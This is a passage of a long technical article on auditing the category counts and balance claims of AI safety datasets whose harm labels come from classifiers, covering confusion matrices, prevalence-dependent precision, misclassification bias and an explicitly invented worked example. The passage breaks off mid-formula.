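# Auditing data coverage claims when category labels come from a classifier

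## What does a coverage claim say?

Safety datasets are collections of prompts, conversations or images that AI developers use to train models to handle harmful requests and to test whether they do. Dataset builders often sort the items into harm categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and publish a table of the number of items in each. A coverage claim is a statement about which categories a dataset contains, how many items each has, or how evenly the items are spread across them. Other people rely on these claims. For example, a company that tests its model on a benchmark with 200 self-harm prompts will treat the score as evidence of how the model handles self-harm.

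In many datasets, a language model assigned each item's category. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), for instance, describes a pool of 875 harmful requests in which a DeepSeek model chose the category of 381. Models mislabel some items, which changes the category counts, so an auditor has to estimate the true counts from the incorrect ones.

Three research traditions can help audit these claims. Quantification, a branch of machine learning, is used when people need the share of items in each category but not the category of any single item. Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani (2021) explain in *LeQua@CLEF2022* that counting a classifier's labels, known as "classify and count", usually estimates those shares poorly. Research on label shift covers cases where category shares differ between the classifier's training data and new data, but the items within each category are similar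 in both. Epidemiologists worked earlier on a version of the problem, estimating how common a disease is from a test that makes errors. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review a correction from 1978 in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

### Four different claims

The weakest coverage claim is that a category is present, and one genuine item makes it true. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a large dataset of images and text, has 15 harm categories and 55 finer classes, some of them small. Radicalization, for example, accounts for 3,103 of 528,916 judgments about requests, or 0.59%. An auditor can confirm presence by reading items under the label until they find a genuine one. Which part of the dataset the claim covers is less obvious. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French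 and found no native-language coverage of self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili. A multilingual dataset can truthfully list self-harm as a category and still be useless for testing how a model handles self-harm in Hausa.

A minimum-count claim is true only if every category has at least n true members. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) has 2,951 prompts in 11 categories, each with at least 200. Three of them (family, sexual content and vulgar language) have exactly 200. If one prompt labeled sexual content belongs in another category, and no prompt labeled otherwise belongs in sexual content, the true count is 199 and the claim is false. Self-harm has 395 prompts, so its count would still meet the minimum after 195 such errors. Errors in opposite directions cancel in a count. If 20 prompts labeled sexual content don't belong there and 20 that do belong are labeled as something else,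 the true count is still 200 and the claim is still true, but a test for sexual content that uses the 200 labeled prompts includes 20 that test something else.

A balance claim is about shares, where a category's share (prevalence, in epidemiology) is the fraction of items that belong to it. *Palette* (2026) presents GenHarm, a dataset with "over 200 samples per domain" and "a balanced distribution". These claims need separate checks, since a dataset with 210 items in each of nine categories and 5,000 in a tenth would meet the minimum but be far from balanced. Strict balance requires equal true counts. *SafeRBench* (2025) describes its 1,128 queries as evenly balanced across categories and risk levels, which under strict balance would mean 188 in each of the six categories. GPT-3.5 assigned preliminary categories to the 24,750 queries in the original pool, and the process also included human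 validation. To the extent that the model's categories survived validation, sampling equal numbers per label guarantees equal label counts but not equal true counts.

A balance claim also needs a measure and a tolerance, because nobody expects exact equality. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, suggest Shannon entropy, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of category i. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. Without a number like this, "balanced" is hard to refute. Zhao (2024), in *Position*, makes much the same criticism of "diversity" after reviewing 135 image and text datasets, and argues that curators should define and measure the property before they claim it.

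The most demanding claim is that a dataset matches some outside population, such as the requests that a chatbot receives in a month. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard distinguish this from covering every group. They call a matching sample a model train set, because it is a miniature with the same proportions, and a sample that covers every group Noah's Ark. In their survey of 108 papers that introduced datasets at the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference, 66 used the coverage notion and 15 the matching notion. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) shows that people use the word "representative" for both. A reader can therefore easily mistake one for the other.

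A balanced dataset will rarely match a population of real requests. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) cite figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, in which the share of sexual content (5.93%) is more than a hundred times that of self-harm (0.05%). A dataset with equal numbers of both would not match that traffic. One that did match would contain very little self-harm, and it may lack some categories entirely. If one request in 10,000 concerns weapons, a random sample of 10,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing none.

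A matching claim also needs a named population with known category shares. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that no one can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. Some builders decline to make the claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on the company's Production Benchmarks are "not representative of average production traffic", because OpenAI built that test around conversations that its existing models handled badly.

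### Harms missing from the list

All of these claims are relative to a taxonomy, the list of categories that the builders chose. HausaSafeLM, the dataset in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), starts from an English dataset with 19 harm categories and drops four: copyright issues, privacy violation, white-collar crime and animal abuse. Its builders judged these specific to the Western world or not salient in the Hausa context, and sampled 10,000 examples evenly from the other 15. Privacy and white-collar crime may matter more to Hausa speakers than the builders judged, but the paper discloses the omission. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) also names the categories it removed from an industry taxonomy, including privacy, and reports that its 987 questions are spread unevenly across 20 subcategories.

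Unstated omissions are harder to spot. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* combined HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT, three well-known collections of harmful requests, and found that none of them covered privacy or suicide and self-harm as the AILuminate taxonomy defines those categories. It added 30 handwritten prompts to fill the gap. *KSAFE-MM* (2026) similarly criticizes an established 13-category scheme for omitting or only partly covering anthropomorphism and some weapons risks. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 72 came with an explicit statement of their blind spots.

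Correcting labels cannot reveal that a category is missing from the list. Suppose a prompt concerns a teenager's dependence on a companion chatbot, and the list offers only fraud, hate, self-harm and weapons. If the model and a human annotator working from the same list both choose self-harm, the auditor counts the label as correct, and the error rate does not reflect the missing category.

An "other" option helps only if the labeller uses it. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 name clusters of safety prompts and told it to mark anything outside the given list as "Other". It never did, perhaps because everything fitted the list or because it tended to choose named categories. To find an omitted harm, an auditor has to look outside the dataset, at a second taxonomy or at records of real events. In *Safe by Benchmark,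 Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. Early on, they found cases that general-purpose harm types could not fully capture, chiefly sexualization, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and over-reliance.

### Two kinds of label and two ways to read a table

An item's model-assigned label is the category that a classifier or language model gives it. Its reference label is the category given by the human procedure that the audit uses as its standard, such as two trained annotators with a third to settle disagreements. Human labels can also be wrong, but for now we treat the reference label as correct.

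Doctors work with the same pair when they compare a convenient test with a "gold standard" that is too costly or invasive to use on everyone. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, go through a study of 2,162 men in which the test was a blood measurement adjusted for the size of the prostate, and the standard was a biopsy. A confusion matrix is a table of how often items of each true category receive each label. This is theirs, with the true status in the rows:

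| True status (biopsy) | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 489 | 10 | 499 |
| No cancer | 1,400 | 263 | 1,663 |
| Total | 1,889 | 273 | 2,162 |

Each row shows how the classifier labels items with the same true status. Sensitivity, or recall, is the fraction of a category's true members that the classifier labels as that category, here 489 of 499, or 98%. Specificity is the fraction of non-members that the classifier leaves out, here 263 of 1,663, or 16%. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 84%.

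Reading down a column gives precision, or positive predictive value, which is the fraction of items labelled as a category that truly belong to it. Of the 1,889 men with a positive test, 489 had cancer, so precision is 26%, even though the test catches 98% of cancers.

That is a reason to ask for the whole confusion matrix. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review, sought the matrix for each study because a single performance figure also reflects how many patients in the test group had the diagnosis. When a study left the matrix out, the reviewers rebuilt it from the sensitivity, the specificity and the make-up of the test group. An auditor can do the same for a classifier whose developers published only those numbers.

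### Why precision depends on the share

Bayes' rule, the formula for turning a conditional probability around, connects the rows to the columns:

precision = (sensitivity × share) ÷ [sensitivity × share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share)]

The numerator is the fraction of all items that belong to the category and get its label. The denominator adds the fraction that get the label by mistake, which grows as the category shrinks.

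*How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* has an example with 1,000 people and a test of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If half the people have the condition, the test detects 450 of the 500 and wrongly flags 100 of the rest, so precision is 450/550, or 82%. If only 5% have it, the test detects 45 of 50 and wrongly flags 190 of 950, so precision for the same test drops to 45/235, or 19%.

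Harm categories can be much rarer than that. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts the share of ChatGPT messages with indicators of suicidal ideation or intent at 0.05%. At that rate, 50 of every 100,000 messages would contain the indicators. A hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would find 45 of the 50, but would also flag about 1,000 of the other 99,950. Its precision would be about 4%, and it would flag about 20 times as many messages as contain the indicators.

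Sensitivity and specificity do not change with the share in this way, because each is calculated from only one row of the table. Treating them as stable is still an assumption. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* notes that it holds if true status is the only thing that affects the result. But the self-harm prompts in one dataset may be blunter, and easier to recognise, than those in another.

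### An invented dataset of 10,000 prompts

The dataset below and its classifier's error rates are invented, so the true counts are known and readers can check estimates against them. Each prompt in the dataset belongs to exactly one category, but OpenAI found that some real messages show signs of more than one kind of risk. The four right-hand columns give the chance that a prompt of each true category receives each model-assigned label.

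| True category | True count | Fraud label | Hate label | Self-harm label | Weapons label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 6,000 | .88 | .04 | .04 | .04 |
| Hate | 3,000 | .05 | .85 | .07 | .03 |
| Self-harm | 900 | .05 | .10 | .80 | .05 |
| Weapons | 100 | .20 | .05 | .05 | .70 |

All four categories are present in the true counts. A claim of at least 100 prompts per category is true, but a claim of at least 200 is false because weapons has fewer than that. The dataset is far from balanced, with 60 fraud prompts for every weapons prompt.

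The diagonal of the table shows the sensitivities, which range from 88% for fraud down to 70% for weapons. If the classifier has exactly these sensitivities, it labels 5,280 + 2,550 + 720 + 70 = 8,620 prompts correctly, so its overall accuracy is 86.2%. Fraud and hate account for 7,830 of the correct labels. If the classifier mislabelled every weapons prompt, its accuracy would still be 85.5%, so good overall accuracy is almost no evidence about how well it labels the smallest category.

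With four categories rather than two, the specificity for one category depends on the mix of the other three as well as on the classifier. The chance that a prompt from another category wrongly gets the weapons label is .04 for fraud, .03 for hate and .05 for self-harm. The specificity for weapons can therefore be anywhere from 95% to 97%.

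## How do safety datasets get their category labels, and how accurate are they?

To find the error rates behind a real dataset's category counts, an auditor must first learn how it was labeled, because different labeling methods produce different errors. Recent datasets use at least five methods, and some combine several.

### Five ways to get a label

The most direct method is to give a language model the list of categories and ask which ones apply. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) used this method to label the chatbot responses in a dataset of 34,248 samples. Human annotators had already labelled whole conversations, but a conversation can be unsafe because of a harmful request even if the chatbot politely refused it. For the conversations marked unsafe, three language models therefore judged whether the response itself was harmful and listed the harm categories. A majority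 vote decided whether the response was harmful, and the response was assigned every category that any of the models named. This union of the three lists misses fewer true members of a category than a single model does, but it also includes every model's false positives. If each model wrongly names a category for 2% of the responses outside it, and the errors are independent, the union wrongly includes nearly 6% of them.

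Guard models are classifiers trained to flag harmful prompts or responses, often with their own taxonomy. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) ran one of them, Llama Guard 3 8B, on about 97,000 prompts and mapped its hazard codes to seven categories. The job took about eight hours on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. They overrode the model's labels where they had better information. For example, Llama Guard often missed personal information, so they added the sensitive-information label to all 1,711 prompts from a synthetic dataset of such information.

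Similarity search can label items without a classifier trained on the categories. The builder writes descriptions of each category, and a model scores how closely each item resembles each description. Each item gets the category of its best-matching description. *SafeAtlas-VL* sorts its images this way.

A builder can also choose the category first, have a model write an item to fit it, and keep that category as the label. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) derived unsafe training prompts for a family of guard models from a taxonomy of 996 labels, 854 of them at the finest level. With this method, the category counts show what the builder requested, even if the model wrote something else. For example, a model asked for a prompt about building weapons may write a harmless question about military history, which is still counted under weapons.

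Finally, people can review labels that models or earlier datasets supplied. For *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) assembled 8,270 harmful Arabic prompts, mostly from existing datasets, and mapped the old categories to the AILuminate taxonomy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 then assessed every prompt. A human adjudicator settled their disagreements, a second reviewer removed prompts that were not really harmful, and a third accepted or rejected each assigned category.

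When the reviewer rejected a prompt's category, the prompt went into a group called "Others". Suppose ten hate prompts are labeled as defamation and the reviewer catches all ten. They move from defamation to "Others", so they are still missing from the hate count. This kind of check raises the precision of the named categories but does not restore the prompts missing from them.

*SalamahBench* also mixes labeling methods. It had too few defamation prompts, so it added 100 based on drafts by GPT-5.6. The prompts from AdvBench had no categories, so a guard model assigned provisional ones. An error rate measured on one of these groups may not hold for the others.

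### SafeAtlas-VL from image to label

*SafeAtlas-VL*, from August 2026, has 1,503,284 training instances. Each is a judgment about an image, a request that accompanies an image, or a response to such a request. The builders began with 238 million candidate images from the web and from image generators. For each of 55 subcategories, GPT-4o and Qwen3.5 wrote keywords and more than 150 scene descriptions, such as "An image of counterfeit money" for financial fraud. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, compared each image with all of these descriptions. The builders kept images whose best score exceeded 0.3 and gave each one the subcategory of its best-matching description and the main category, one of 15, to which that subcategory belongs.

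Some descriptions fit more than one subcategory. The paper's sample of descriptions lists "An image of illegal drug production" under both drug-related crimes and misinformation about illegal drugs, which have different parent categories. An image that matches this description best gets the same score for both subcategories, so the score can't be used to choose between them. Of the 528,916 requests, 3,565 were labeled as drug-related crimes and 297 (0.06%) as misinformation about illegal drugs. If a tenth of those 3,565 requests belonged in the misinformation subcategory, its true count would be more than twice the published one.

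Language models next wrote up to four requests for each image and up to four responses to each request. Their instructions included the image's category, and a different model checked that the result fitted it. Separately, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o each chose a safety level and a category for the image alone, and the builders discarded the cases where the two disagreed. This agreement check covers only the 228,727 judgments about images. Requests and responses make up the other 85% of the dataset, and their harm categories come from the original image match. Three guard models judged how unsafe the requests and responses were, but not the kind of harm.

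The guard models still affect the category counts, because an item that all three label safe gets the category "none". The builders tested the three guards on two older datasets with safety labels. Among the items that all three guards labelled safe, 2.7% of requests and 6.6% of responses were unsafe. If the same rates held in *SafeAtlas-VL*, about 2,100 of the 78,570 requests labelled "none" and about 9,400 of the 141,730 responses would belong in a harm category but be missing from the published counts for those categories.

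Privacy and dangerous information together account for 38% of the image judgments that have a harm category, but less than 4% of such request judgments. Some of this gap may be real, since a harmless picture can accompany a harmful request and the builders sampled the two groups separately. But the two groups also got their categories by different methods, and the published tables do not show how much each cause contributes. A claim about the dataset's coverage of privacy should therefore specify whether it is based on image or request judgments.

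### Why 94.3% and 76.7% can both be true

Two very different accuracy figures accompany *SafeAtlas-VL*. The first comes from a human audit of 100 images from each of the 15 categories, with one request and one response per image. Reviewers judged 94.3% of these 4,500 items to be correct. They checked whether each item fitted its assigned category, whether the request related to the image, and whether the response addressed the request, so some of the errors may not be category errors. The figure describes a draft, and the released version may be better, because the builders used the reviewers' findings to improve the descriptions and instructions before the final construction pass.

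The second figure comes from a guard model that the builders trained on the finished dataset and tested on 3,900 held-out items. The guard named the expected category for 2,990 of them (76.7%), compared with 73.3% for GPT-5.4. It did best on risky financial practices (259 of 293, or 88%) and worst on false beliefs (60 of 114, or 53%). The held-out items came from the same pipeline as the training data, so the expected categories appear to be the pipeline's own labels. When the guard's answer differs from the label, either could be wrong.

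The guard's task was also harder than the reviewers'. The reviewers judged whether a given label fitted, while the guard had to pick one of 15 categories. A racist insult fits both "unfair", which includes racial discrimination, and "toxic", which includes insults. A reviewer could accept either label, but the guard scores zero if its choice differs from the dataset's label. Its most frequent error was of this kind, with 26 "unfair" items labelled "toxic". The builders found a similarly low match when people chose severity labels independently. Five annotators rated 600 items on a five-level scale, and their most common rating matched the dataset's original level for only 52.5% of the items.

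94.3% is the more relevant figure for judging whether individual labels are defensible, but it is less useful for checking category counts. If many items fit two categories equally well, the count for each depends on how the pipeline breaks ties, even if reviewers approve every label.

Nor is 94.3% the share of correct labels in the dataset as a whole. An audit with equal numbers per category gives defamation as much weight as toxic content, although the dataset has 1,801 defamation requests and 52,714 toxic ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers found 90 of 100 toxic requests correct and 99 of 100 defamation requests. The average in the audit would be 94.5%, but the accuracy over all 54,515 requests would be 90.3%. With the two results swapped, the audit average would still be 94.5%, while the accuracy over all the requests would be 98.7%. The remedy is to weight each category's result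 by the number of items with that label:

overall accuracy = Σ (fraction of items labelled i × precision of label i)

This requires the 15 separate results, and the builders give the pooled one.

Sampling equal numbers from each category ensures that small categories get a proper check, but this benefit applies only to the 15 categories, not to their subcategories. The subcategory with 297 requests makes up about 2% of its parent category, so a random sample of 100 items from that parent would include about two from the subcategory. The audit therefore provides almost no evidence about subcategories of that size.

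### Precision from 93% to 13%

A pooled figure can hide large differences between categories. Lambros and Wilson (2026) published separate estimates for each category in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. The OWASP list ranks security risks in software built on language models. To compare that ranking with real incidents, Lambros and Wilson had three language models sort 6,639 incident reports using a taxonomy of 20 risks. The estimated precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions, but 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses, which concern the numerical representations that many systems use to search documents. The models often gave the latter label to incidents in which someone had tampered with a model's data, which the taxonomy lists as a separate risk.

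When precision is measured by hand, a reviewer who sees the model's answer may be inclined to accept it. Lambros and Wilson addressed this with a blind stage. One reviewer, who was also an author, labelled 1,200 incidents from the text alone, then saw the three models' votes and made a final decision. The blind labels differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases (about 900) and the final labels in 46% (553), so the reviewer moved to the models' answer in a net of about 350 cases after seeing the votes. The votes may have helped the reviewer catch mistakes, or they may have swayed the reviewer, and with only one reviewer there is no way to tell. In *SafeAtlas-VL* and *SalamahBench*, reviewers checked category labels that were already assigned, so neither paper allows this comparison.

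Some of the estimates rest on very little data. One category's estimated precision of 33% is based on a single checked incident, and its 90% interval runs from 3% to 78%. The hand checks for precision covered only incidents from security databases. Lambros and Wilson did not directly measure precision for the 342 reports from a database of wider AI harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, so they assumed that all precision values were equally likely.

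They also give conflicting accounts of incidents that fit none of the 20 risks. In one place they write that the models could label an incident out of scope and that 2,394 incidents received that label. In another they write that the classifier never uses the label, although about 38% of the reviewed incidents belong under it. If the second account is right, every out-of-scope incident inflates the count of some category.

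### When the categories themselves overlap

A better model will not fix every error. Cruz Filho and colleagues tested Llama Guard and several smaller models on prompts from other benchmarks and measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. On the most balanced part of the test, Llama Guard scored 0.78 for physical harm but only 0.42 for harmful advice and 0.38 for illicit acts. On the full test, the score for harmful advice fell to about 0.20 for models of every size, from 4 million to 8 billion parameters. The models correctly labelled only about 14% of the harmful advice prompts and labelled most of the rest as either safe or illicit acts.

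The researchers blame their definition of harmful advice, which they had extended beyond bad medical, legal or financial guidance to cover any harm that comes about through advice. Under that definition, a request for tips on laundering money counts as both harmful advice and an illicit act. They recommend returning to the narrower definition and classifying advice on how to commit an act under the category for that act.

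The failure across model sizes is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the smaller models learned from Llama Guard's labels and would have inherited its mistakes. Llama Guard was also at a disadvantage because only its specialized advice code maps to harmful advice. In addition, the test's correct answers were translated from other benchmarks' categories, and the researchers had not compared these translations with human judgment. But the errors do tend towards the neighbouring category, as expected if the two overlap, and none of these alternative explanations suggests that a larger model would solve the problem.

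Lambros and Wilson describe a case with three overlapping categories. A deepfake video that spreads political disinformation fits one category as misinformation, another as an abuse of AI as a weapon, and a third because it works through video rather than text. If each item can have only one label, the video is counted only in the category the classifier assigns. Converting an older dataset can also hide overlap. One source for *SalamahBench* scored each prompt on several kinds of harm, and Abdelnasser and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring kind. A prompt that was both insulting and violent therefore counts towards only one of those categories.

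Allowing several labels per item helps only if the labeller uses them. Cruz Filho and colleagues' format permits any combination of the seven categories, but in the part of their data licensed for commercial use, only 13 of 25,997 unsafe prompts have two labels. An auditor therefore needs a written rule for items that fit more than one category before measuring any error rate. Without one, the classifier and the human reviewer can choose different but reasonable labels, and the audit will record an error. Two human reviewers can differ for the same reason.

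### What the papers disclose

These papers more often report an overall figure than a full confusion matrix for the method that produced the labels. Ghosh and colleagues report about 74% agreement among their human annotators on whole conversations, which doesn't measure the accuracy of the categories that the three language models assigned to responses. *SafeAtlas-VL* includes a matrix of all 15 categories, but it compares the guard's answers with the dataset's labels, so it can't show how often the labels are wrong.

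Cruz Filho and colleagues come closer by reporting a confusion matrix for Llama Guard, which labelled their data. They measured its errors on separate benchmarks rather than on a sample of the 97,000 prompts, so an auditor who used the matrix would have to assume that Llama Guard makes the same errors on those prompts as on the benchmarks.

Documentation of the labelling steps can be useful even without error rates. Abdelnasser and colleagues publish the tables that map each source dataset's categories to their own. One maps "Insult" to hate speech. Since their definition of hate speech requires a protected attribute, such as religion or ethnicity, a reader can see that ordinary insults may have entered the hate category unless the human reviewer caught them.

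Lambros and Wilson made the most useful disclosure among these papers. They released all 1,200 reviewed incidents with the blind label, the models' consensus and the final decision in separate fields. Anyone can use these records to build one confusion matrix with the blind labels and another with the final ones, and see how much the error rates depend on which labels are used.

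## How does classifier error distort the apparent distribution?

An auditor who knows a classifier's confusion matrix can calculate how its errors are likely to change each category's count. A category loses the members that the classifier labels as something else and gains the items from other categories that get its label. If the losses and gains differ, the published count is wrong.

### From true shares to labelled shares

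Every prompt with the weapons label has some true category. The total is therefore the number of fraud prompts that got the label, plus the number of hate prompts that got it, and so on, including the weapons prompts that the classifier labelled correctly. Each of these numbers is, on average, a true count multiplied by an entry in the confusion matrix. In terms of shares:

labelled share of category j = Σᵢ sᵢ × mᵢⱼ

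Here sᵢ is the true share of category i, and mᵢⱼ is the chance that an item of true category i receives label j. This forward equation gives the labelled shares from the true ones, whereas an auditor has the labelled shares and needs to work back to the true ones. *Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias* (Kloos, Meertens and colleagues, 2021) gives the equation in matrix form and assumes that all items in a category have the same chance of each label. The equation also holds when some items are harder to classify than others, as long as mᵢⱼ is the average over category i's items in that dataset.

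For weapons in the invented dataset of 10,000 prompts, the sum is:

6,000 × .04 + 3,000 × .03 + 900 × .05 + 100 × .70 = 240 + 90 + 45 + 70 = 445

The same calculation for every category gives this table:

| Category | True count | Missed members | False entries | Labelled count | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 6,000 | 720 | 215 | 5,495 | 96.1% |
| Hate | 3,000 | 450 | 335 | 2,885 | 88.4% |
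| Self-harm | 900 | 180 | 455 | 1,175 | 61.3% |
| Weapons | 100 | 30 | 375 | 445 | 15.7% |

The classifier labels 445 prompts as weapons, 4.45 times the true count of 100, and only 70 of those 445 are about weapons. Most of the false positives are fraud prompts. The classifier gives the weapons label to just 4% of fraud prompts, but that is 240 prompts, more than twice the true weapons count.

Raising the classifier's sensitivity for weapons prompts would make this count less accurate. If sensitivity rose from 70% to 100% and nothing else changed, the count would rise from 445 to 475, while the true number is 100. At 70% sensitivity, the count would be right only if the classifier also mislabeled 30 of the other 9,900 prompts as weapons, offsetting the 30 it missed. That would be a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with the actual rate of 3.8%.

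These are expected counts, and real ones would vary by chance. If the classifier errs independently on each prompt, the weapons count will usually fall within about 40 of 445. In a larger dataset, the chance variation is proportionally smaller, but the bias remains. With 100 times as many prompts in the same proportions, the count would usually fall within about 400 of 44,500, while the true number would be 10,000. Kloos, Meertens and colleagues warn that some researchers mistake this stability for accuracy because they assume that noise cancels out in a large dataset.

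### When errors cancel

Errors cancel in a category's count when the classifier wrongly includes as many items as it misses, which can happen even with a poor classifier. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 1,000 positive items and 500 negative ones. The classifier misses 170 positives and wrongly accepts 170 negatives, so it counts exactly 1,000 positives despite labeling only 77% of the items correctly.

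A much better classifier can give a worse count. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that looks for solar panels in satellite images of roofs. It correctly classifies 98% of roofs with panels and 97% of roofs without them. In a town of 1,000 houses where 100 have panels, it finds 98 of those and wrongly adds 27 others, so its total of 125 is 25% too high.

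An auditor can't tell from overall accuracy how far off a count is, or in which direction. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), which used language models to code text about homelessness, makes the same point about F1 and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. A model can score moderately well on either while consistently assigning a category too often or too rarely.

### The share at which the bias is zero

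For a category and its complement, the forward equation has two terms. If s is the category's true share, then:

labelled share = sensitivity × s + (1 − specificity) × (1 − s)

Missed members make up (1 − sensitivity) × s of the dataset, and false entries make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − s). Setting these equal and solving for s gives the only share at which an imperfect classifier's count is right on average:

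s₀ = (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, rearrange the equation to show what happens at other shares:

labelled share = s + (2 − sensitivity − specificity) × (s₀ − s)

The second term is the bias. Its size is proportional to the distance between the true share and s₀. It is positive when the true share is below s₀ and negative when it is above, so the classifier overstates small shares and understates large ones.

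Lee and colleagues apply this to language models that judge whether an answer is correct. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, s₀ is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. This judge would give a score of 60% to a system that answers half the questions correctly, and 84% to one that answers 90% correctly. For the solar-panel classifier, s₀ is 0.03/0.05, or 60%, so the classifier overstates the number of roofs with panels in any town where fewer than 60% have them.

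The value of s₀ depends on the ratio of the two error rates, not their size. Halving both rates halves the bias at every share but leaves s₀ unchanged. In the example from dos Reis and colleagues, the count was exact because the true share of positives was two-thirds, equal to the classifier's s₀. Given 500 positives and 1,000 negatives instead, the same classifier would count 415 + 340 = 755 positives, 51% too many.

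In the invented dataset, comparing each category with the other three combined gives the following:

| Category | True share | Share at which the bias is zero | Labelled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 60% | 30.9% | 54.95% |
| Hate | 30% | 24.2% | 28.85% |
| Self-harm | 9% | 20.0% | 11.75% |
| Weapons | 1% | 11.2% | 4.45% |

The classifier undercounts fraud and hate because their shares are above their zero-bias shares, and overcounts self-harm and weapons because theirs are below. These thresholds change with the mix of categories because specificity depends on that mix. All four counts would be right at once only if the dataset contained about 3,960 fraud, 2,819 hate, 2,067 self-harm and 1,154 weapons prompts.

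The same bias shrinks differences between datasets. Suppose weapons prompts make up 1% of one dataset and 5% of another, and the other three categories keep the same proportions to each other. The labelled shares would be 4.5% and 7.1%, so a fivefold difference would look like a 1.6-fold difference. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) warns that a similar bias can distort comparisons between periods or groups. It found that models assigned some labels more often than human annotators did and others less often.

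### Categories with no true members

When a category's true share is zero, the forward equation reduces to the false positive rate. If someone removed all 100 weapons prompts from the invented dataset, the classifier would still label an expected 375 of the remaining 9,900 prompts as weapons. The category would appear to satisfy a claim of at least 200 prompts per category, even though it contained no real weapons prompts. The published count would fall only from 445 to 375, so a reader could not tell from the count whether the category was small or empty.

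Something like this may have happened in bird recordings from a zoo in Abu Dhabi. In *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (Saeed, Mikhaylov and colleagues, 2026), BirdNET, a model that identifies birds by sound, made 517 high-confidence detections of nine species that were unlikely to be living wild there in July. The tawny owl, a woodland bird of Europe and Asia, accounted for 466 of them, some with confidence as high as 0.999. The researchers think the sounds came from captive animals or from something other than birds. If captive tawny owls made them, the label was right, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the species lives wild there.

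The tawny owl detections add only one species to the list. False positives spread across many categories add far more. In a simulation, Saeed and colleagues created communities of 40 species from a pool of 100, with about 3,000 true detections, and then added false detections equal to 30% of the true ones, assigned at random across the pool. Each species received about nine false detections, enough to make all 100 appear present.

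A higher confidence threshold removes false positives, but it also removes correct detections. In the same recordings from a savanna site in Zimbabwe, the classifier detected 62 species at a threshold of 0.10, 21 at 0.50 and 10 at 0.90. The number of categories in a dataset can depend just as heavily on the threshold its builders chose, so an auditor should ask which threshold they used.

### From counts to measures of balance

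Builders often summarise a distribution in one number, and classifier errors can raise or lower that number. One such measure is the effective number of categories, the exponential of Shannon entropy. It equals four for four equally large categories and falls towards one as a single category's share approaches 100%. Ecologists call it Hill-Shannon diversity when the categories are species.

The next table compares the classifier used so far with a second invented one that defaults to fraud. The second classifier labels every fraud prompt correctly, but it also mislabels 40% of the prompts in every other category as fraud and labels the remaining 60% correctly. Its overall accuracy is 84.0%, close to the first classifier's 86.2%.

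| | True labels | First classifier | Classifier that defaults to fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 6,000 | 5,495 | 7,600 |
| Hate | 3,000 | 2,885 | 1,800 |
| Self-harm | 900 | 1,175 | 540 |
| Weapons | 100 | 445 | 60 |
| Non-empty categories | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Largest count ÷ smallest | 60 | 12.3 | 127 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.930 | 1.078 | 0.706 |
| Effective number of categories | 2.54 | 2.94 | 2.02 |

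The number of non-empty categories is right in both cases, but it is a weak check because it would still be four under the first classifier if the weapons category were empty. The smallest count and the ratio of largest to smallest are the least reliable measures here because they depend on the weapons count, which has the largest relative error. With the first classifier, the dataset appears to satisfy a minimum of 400 prompts per category, although the true minimum is 100.

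Entropy uses all the categories, but small ones can have a large effect on it. Weapons prompts make up 1% of the dataset, yet the change in their share accounts for 63% of the rise in entropy under the first classifier. A category that grows from 1% to 4.45% adds more entropy than fraud or hate would if it changed by the same number of prompts.

The two classifiers differ in where their errors go. Suppose a classifier with K categories gives each wrong label with the same probability b. The forward equation then becomes:

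labelled share = b + (1 − K × b) × s

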